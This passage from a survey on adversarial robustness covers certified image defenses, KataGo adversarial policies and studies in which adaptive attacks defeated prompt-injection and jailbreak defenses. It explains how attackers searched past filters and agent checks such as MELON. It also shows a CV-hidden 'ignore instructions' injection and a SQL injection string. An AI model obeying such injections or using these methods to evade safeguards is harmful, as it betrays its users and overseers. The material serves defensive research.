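In words, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, ask $f$ for a label, repeat, and answer with the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance $R$ of $x$, where

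$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the whole cloud moves by $r$, but it still overlaps the old one, so the probabilities can change only so much. They change most if $f$ gives the top class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. (This follows from an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics.) That boundary starts out $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the center of the cloud, and the move brings the center $r/\sigma$ closer to it. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least

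$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big).$$

By the same reasoning, any other class has a probability of at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The top class remains the most probable as long as the first expression is larger than the second, and solving for $r$ gives $r<R$.

Take $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about -1.28,

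$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64.$$

If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the top class keeps at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the bound falls to 50%, so the guarantee ends.

This argument holds however the attacker chose the image and whatever the attacker knows. Attackers broke the randomized defenses of 2018 by averaging over the random choices, but smoothing already does that averaging, and the theorem is about the average. The noise isn't a secret key, so the proof covers even an attacker with the parameters, the value of $\sigma$ and unlimited computing power.

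Cohen and colleagues also showed that the guarantee is tight. For any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would produce a different smoothed prediction, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about $f$.

In practice, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. This limits the certified radius even when every copy gets the same label. Suppose the defender accepts one chance in a thousand of a wrong certificate. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma=0.5$. With 10,000 unanimous copies, which take a hundred times as much computation, the radius roughly doubles to 1.60.

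Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show how fast the guarantee weakens. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and guaranteed out to the given distance.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Certified distance | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

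At the time, no other certified defense worked on images of that size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes later work that added adversarial training to smoothing and obtained larger certified radii. It also lists several negative results on the limits of smoothing.

### Lost accuracy, compute and other distances

Both defenses make a classifier less accurate on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 98 models for the standard CIFAR-10 threat model had clean accuracy averaging 12.0 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below an ordinary model with the same or a similar design. The second comparison is fairer to adversarial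 training, though more than half of those matches were approximate. On ImageNet, where every match was direct, the robust models averaged 8.5 points below their ordinary counterparts.

The current leader loses less accuracy. It scores 93.68%, 5.8 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%, but it still misclassifies 6.3 images per hundred instead of 0.5.

A hypothetical case shows one way this loss of accuracy can arise. Suppose a network can rely on one bold clue that is right 90% of the time, or on a hundred faint ones that together are right 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse all the faint clues, but not the bold one, with tiny changes across the image. After ordinary training, the network relies on the faint clues and scores 99% on clean images but close to zero under attack. Adversarial training makes it rely on the bold clue instead, so it scores 90% in both cases. In randomized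 smoothing, the noise itself hides the faint clues, so accuracy falls as $\sigma$ rises.

Adversarial training slows down training, but the finished network runs at normal speed. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Smoothing slows down classification because it has to run the network many times for each image.

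Neither defense promises anything outside its own distance measure and limit. A certified Euclidean distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single value by 163 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, it allows less than half a step each. An attacker who may change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps can move it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the certificate in the worked example would not cover the attacks that adversarial training aims to resist. In the other direction, Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on attacks with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness under other measures. Within the same measure, accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' handwritten digits dropped sharply once the attacker went a little past the limit used in training. (Whether real attackers would respect any such limit is a separate matter.)

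### Whether more scale closes the gap

Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%, while robust accuracy is under 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For artificial images of perfect quality it reduces to

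$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, and $E$ remains however large the network gets.

The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data, and a network with less than a third of the parameters beat it using the same amount of training computation. With more computation, they set the 73.71% record. But the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times what their best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

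They then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and the group judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly matched their original labels. In some, a different object had appeared, and the network and most of the people made the same mistake. So changes within the limit of 8 steps can alter what a person sees in a picture, at least when the attacked network is robust. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

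Assuming people would have labeled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to where the curve levels off. This agreement may be partly luck, since it rests on three people and one network's adversarial images. The people also had an advantage because the attack targeted the network, not them.

The ceiling therefore explains about ten points of the shortfall. The rest is a real gap between networks and people, and it has not closed since. As of April 2026, the leaderboard's top result was nearly two years old.

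Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric reason to doubt that scale alone will help. They estimated the number of independent directions in which images can vary while a network still assigns them to the same class with high confidence. Real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20 directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number for a class such as "cat" was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so almost any starting image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the most robust were far above real photographs.

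Training on far more data did not remove the problem. CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and captions, had a figure of over 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". But CLIP had no adversarial training, so this result is evidence only about the effect of more data. The high figure may also be partly a product of how it was measured. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If the network is easy to fool, the images they collected are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction.

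## Twelve language-model defenses, 2025

By 2025, many designers of language-model defenses had gone back to testing them on fixed lists of known attacks. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, searched for new attacks on twelve of these defenses. They reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 that they got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. USENIX Security published the paper in 2026.

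### Why static tests came back

Nasr and colleagues blame the relapse mainly on the lack of a reliable, computationally efficient attack on text. For images, researchers had PGD, which takes little compute. The best-known equivalent for language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Skilled people often do better by trial and error, but testing with many people is expensive.

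So designers took shortcuts when testing their defenses. Some reused published attack prompts, which had worked on earlier models, and others ran a general-purpose search on a small budget. Benchmarks made it easy to test without adaptive attacks. AgentDojo, for example, gives an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) simulated tasks and plants injections in the material it reads, but it comes only with static attacks.

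Even designers who ran a search usually used a program such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore call adaptive testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Defensive distillation was also tested only against a static attack in 2015, but that attack computed new images from the defended network's own parameters. A fixed list contains the same prompts for every defense, so it is an even weaker test.

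### Four ways to search for an attack

All the attacks in the study repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring them against the defended system, and using the promising ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues carried out this cycle in four ways.

The researchers tried the gradient method, GCG, on only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training spends five rounds proposing a text, reading the defended system's reply and a score, and trying again. The attack runs 32 of these sessions for each case and adjusts the attacking model's parameters to favor proposals that scored well.

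The evolutionary search kept a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro read some of them with their results and wrote eight new versions. Another model graded each version from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

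More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and tool use, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

Automated attackers sometimes learned to exploit the score. Against one defense, an attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence of how robust the defense was. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

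### Results for the four families

| Family | Defense | What it does | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95 |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95 |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against known jailbreaks | 98 |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks prepared in advance | 100 |
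| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injections prepared in advance | 100 |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections prepared in advance | 96 |
| Filter | Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90 |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 94 |
| Filter | Model Armor | Screens text with a proprietary Google detector | 90 |
| Filter | PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71 |
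| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret | All cases |
| Hidden check | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95 |

Reinforcement learning produced the results for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and evolutionary search produced the rest. The success rates are not strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each design team's test procedure. In the AgentDojo tests, an attack counts as successful in a scenario if any of its attempts works.

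AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. Like cascade adversarial training in 2018, MetaSecAlign and the other two training-based defenses were trained on saved attacks instead of fresh ones computed at every step.

As with the image detectors of 2017, an attacker can search for an input that fools both the filter and the main model. Nasr and colleagues used the filter's confidence score to guide the search. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office text, so a filter could not catch them without also blocking a lot of harmless material.

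Data Sentinel's detector was trained against an attacker who adapts to it, rather than just tested on a fixed list of attacks. It missed almost nothing in its original tests, which included some adaptive attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker also did badly at first. Midway through its training, it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved quickly until it could get past the detector and make the model do a different task. Similarly, the image defenses of 2020 had been tested with adaptive attacks that were too weak.

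### The part played by the underlying model

Eight of the defenses ran on AgentDojo, and seven of them work with any model. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's static template and for the search, along with the share of the user's tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search, GPT-5 Mini (%) | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
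|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The static template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so adding a defense that did nothing would have produced a perfect score on the static test. The 1% for Spotlighting is misleading for a similar reason, because it was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists such templates. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static template's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

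The search was also less successful on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would break it too. They say that the prompting defenses add no robustness over the undefended model. This fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Results vary a good deal from run to run, so repeated runs would be needed to show whether this difference is real.

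PIGuard looks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's robustness may come from blocking too much, and it is unclear how much would remain if someone tuned it to allow ordinary tasks.

### MELON and the value of knowing the design

MELON runs the agent once on the user's request and again on a dummy request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection. The check depends partly on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request.

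Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON using a search that had no information about how the defense worked. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. When they gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it quickly began to target that difference between the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

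This is a rare measurement of both parts of the adaptive-adversary assumption, that the attacker knows the defense and moves second. AgentDojo's static attack template succeeded against MELON in 23% of scenarios on the same model. An attacker who moved second and learned from the system's replies, without knowing the design, succeeded in 76%. Knowing the design raised that to 95%, which reduced the share of scenarios in which MELON held from 24% to 5%. These figures are rough, because they concern one defense on one model, and a better static attack might have narrowed the gap between the first two success rates. But they suggest that keeping MELON's design secret would have provided much less protection than the static test implied.

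### Eight defenses of small agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result six months earlier. Its attacks had full white-box access to eight defenses and succeeded more than half the time against every one. The agents used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the evaluation had 100 test cases.

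They started from GCG and changed its objective to suit each defense. Against detectors they minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}},$$

where the first term is small when the agent starts to carry out the injected instruction and the second is small when the detector judges the text harmless. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. One fine-tuned detector had flagged 61% of the original injections. It flagged 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

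For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tested strings that GCG had optimized against the same agent with no defense. Both columns use optimized strings, so the difference between them comes from adapting the attack to the defense.

| Defense | Agent | Unadapted GCG (%) | Adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
| Rejecting improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22 | 61 |
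| Paraphrasing the input | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing the input | Llama3-8B | 8 | 54 |

GCG's strings look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text catches many of them. Zhan and colleagues used a slower method that builds more natural text from left to right. They tested only one defense at a time, and both models were weak by the standards of 2025. They also had white-box access, which most attackers on a commercial system would lack. But they optimized only for the agent's first action, so a better attack might have done more damage in the test cases that required two actions.

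### People against the search

The contest and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues caution that this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search was therefore about as good as a dedicated contestant, and much of the human advantage probably came from the number of people taking part.

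A success rate of 100% also doesn't mean that individual attempts usually worked. In one MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, compared with 0.4% when MELON was on. An attacker with hundreds of tries will probably get through, but most single attempts fail. (The contest's rates are noisy because skill varied widely and some people may have submitted attempts in bulk. In another challenge, people succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it.)

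### Later tests, 2026

Researchers kept finding gaps between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported results for several defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defenses in the static tests, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time.

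JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's inner-layer outputs and had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. It raises an alarm only if two signals are both high, so an attacker needs to suppress just one. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, used this to reach success rates of up to 53.4%. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their attacks succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most designers run, but they were attacking their own defense, and the record of the image defenses is a reason to wait for independent attacks.

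Newer commercial models resist attacks much better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The success rate was between 0% and 1% on the first attempt and between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds to learn from the replies. Part of that increase may come simply from having more tries. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

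Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a stronger search in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They used 16 cooperating agents, which shared notes and could test up to 320 injections per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, they obtained these results over 100 scenarios.

| Model under attack | Success within 150 queries (%) | Success within the full budget (%) |
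|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini Flash models as attackers, those models made almost no progress against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 queries. A team with access only to those attackers could have run a properly adaptive test and concluded that Argon was immune.

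The scenarios may overstate the danger to users. The attacker's goal was a harmless, unrelated action, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft, and Google's defenses outside the model were turned off. A smaller test on AgentDojo had those defenses on and used a version of the attack with a weaker attacking model and only 25 queries. That attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

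Kurakin and colleagues also say that human testing may be close to saturation, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of injections from a public contest. But people wrote those injections against earlier models. Reusing them is a static test, which doesn't measure how well the same people would do against the new models.

Some defense papers still limit their claims to static attacks, but at least one, *RAISED* (2026), now does so openly. *RAISED* trains a model to resist injections, and it also tried an automated adaptive attack. In most configurations, the attack succeeded too rarely to learn anything. The paper left these runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

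### Filtering the output in code

One kind of defense uses ordinary program code instead of a model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbot configurations, including one with no defense. The chatbot's hidden instructions contained three secrets, and an attacking model tried to extract them over as many as 500 rounds, learning from the replies. Here the user is the attacker, so these attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. In two of the configurations, code compared each reply with the hidden instructions and blocked it if it repeated any part of them.

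Those two configurations leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000. Every defense they tested on its own without this filter failed within 300 rounds. The one that lasted longest, which puts security rules at both ends of the hidden instructions, looked nearly perfect after 25 rounds but failed at round 277.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring program searched replies for much the same thing that the filter blocked, exact pieces of the hidden instructions. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let the reply through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The attacker also learned from this score, which did not reward such methods. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scorer miss encoded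 and reworded leaks.

The paper also concludes that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, but one of its results doesn't fit this conclusion. When the researchers combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10. Leaking a single full secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack revealed one in full. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

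The filter's strength is that no wording can change how it compares strings. It suits secrets that a developer can list in advance, but it can't detect a dangerous answer that nobody has listed or stop an agent from sending money to the wrong person.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's actions. It assumes that injected text may fool a model and limits what the agent can then do. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

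Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a plumber's invoice in their email and pay it. The first model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages, the instruction may influence the second model's output, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that forwards messages.

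The attacker can still try to supply a false account number, so the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these records and allows or refuses the call. For example, it could refuse a payment to an account number that came from an email, or ask the user to confirm the payment.

CaMeL is meant to work even when the attacker knows its design. Like the proof behind randomized smoothing, its protection comes from how the system works rather than from a failed search for attacks. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because in most of the scenarios the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything from the attacker, so their attacks would certainly have failed. They suggest testing such defenses on tasks in which the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

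CaMeL is also hardest to use on these tasks. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar, text from a stranger has to influence an action. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who get too many requests stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent an injection from producing a false summary. Its designers demonstrated two ways for information to leak indirectly, including through an error the attacker triggers on purpose.

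Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with it. A developer also has to rebuild the agent around the interpreter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task completion comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning. Nasr and colleagues consider the loss noticeable. Seven points is small compared with the 35 points lost with PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but CaMeL's loss would presumably be larger where more tasks depend on what the agent reads.

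Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, but a language model writes and updates the list. Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at that model, using Qwen2.5-7B both to run the agent and to write the list. A static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

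The adaptive attack's lower success rate is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The attacker could have kept the static attack and succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the lower rate suggests a poor adaptive attack, much like the warning signs from 2018. Narisetty and colleagues say the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. The study comes from a security company and has not passed peer review. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

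## Patched Go programs and prompt injection: why fixing flaws one by one failed

When an attack on ordinary software succeeds, programmers look for the flaw that allowed it and fix it. This works often enough that people tend to expect the same of neural networks. The bug-fixing expectation is the belief that a flaw has a location where a developer can repair it, that it stays repaired, and that each repair leaves fewer flaws. Security engineers usually hold this belief alongside the adaptive-adversary assumption, but it has fared much worse in machine learning. The best-documented failures are a Go program that its developers kept retraining and chatbots that follow instructions hidden in emails.

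### Why the expectation works for ordinary code

Suppose an online shop multiplies price by quantity to calculate a bill, and a customer discovers that ordering -3 books produces a refund. A programmer can trace the refund to the line that does the multiplication and add a check there for negative quantities. The rest of the program, including the search page and the delivery dates, stays the same, so the shop has one flaw fewer. The line won't change again unless someone edits it, and the programmer can save the order for -3 books as a test to run on every later version.

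This is only roughly true, because repairs sometimes introduce new mistakes and some flaws come from how correct pieces interact. But it is true enough to support a system for reporting flaws. Someone who finds one tells the vendor privately, the vendor issues a patch, and users install it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes in *Securing AI* that such practices have developed over 40 years and often shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it.

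### A rule that stopped one attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player who surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead. Visits per move measure the amount of search, and KataGo gets stronger with more of them.

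Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program could only make legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, using KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

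The resulting program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the program took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It played Go badly and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo was using, a few stray enemy stones were enough to make KataGo lose a large territory.

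Wang and colleagues fixed the early-pass flaw with a hand-written rule that KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it cannot lose. The attacking program then lost all 1,000 games. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, and when they trained a new attack, they confirmed that it never won through an early pass. The flaw was much like an ordinary bug, because a programmer could forbid the bad move in the code around the network and the repair lasted.

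### The attack that kept coming back

The new attack exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

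This cyclic attack also won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule had not created the weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

No simple rule could forbid this mistake, so in December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and they started 0.08% of these games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further against the new network, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The retrained attack still captured a ring, in a slightly different way.

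Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defense against new attacks. One was KataGo's own continued retraining. By December 2023, the original cyclic attack no longer won any games, but a new version won 65% of them. Another new attack, which did not use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones that it could not win back because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024, but another new cyclic attack beat the May 2024 version more than half the time.

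For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of retraining. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attack and then trained a new attack against the result. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attacks, but the last attack won 42% at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate attack without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, starting from an early program that did not use rings. It still developed into a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

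The third defense replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for telling whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that, with enough search, the program plays at the level of top humans, but it also lost to cyclic attacks.

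| Change to the Go program | Win rate of the original attack afterwards | Win rate of a new attack | Visits per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such training, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, to May 2024 | Not given | 56% | 65,536 |
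| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

(In the first row, the original attack is the one that induced early passes. The others refer to the first cyclic attack, except that the figure for the nine rounds covers all the attacks used in training.)

The two columns of win rates come from static and adaptive tests of the same defenses, and the adaptive-adversary assumption predicts the gap between them. The expectation that flaws could be fixed one by one, like software bugs, held up less well. The cyclic flaw may have had a rough location, since Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer of the network that responded differently to a ring than to the same position with the ring broken. Retraining changed those channels in a similar way. But the developers couldn't identify the mistake in those channels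 and correct it directly, so they had to supply examples and hope that the network would generalize from them, which it did poorly. People, by contrast, find the different versions of the attack about equally easy to defend against, and novices can easily be taught how.

Retraining did increase the computation needed for attacks, and more search reduced the win rate of some attacks to a low level. Wang and colleagues thought that much more retraining might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might be enough, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. So the Go studies don't prove that repeated repair must fail, but KataGo's developers had tried it for about a year and a half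 without success.

### How SQL injection was different

Prompt injection got its name in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a website lets a customer look up orders by typing a name, and inserts the name into a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

An attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The command becomes

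`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. Because the two are separate, the database treats whatever the customer types as a name, including any quotation marks. The programmer doesn't need to anticipate what an attacker might type.

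In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there whose surname the Centre does not give, calls the analogy between the two attacks tempting but dangerous. His example is a recruiter who asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single text and predicts the next token. Its input has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query.

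A developer can put markers around the CV or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority. But the markers are just more text, and training changes only how likely the model is to obey the CV. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and he advises developers to limit what a fooled model can do, as CaMeL does. He also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

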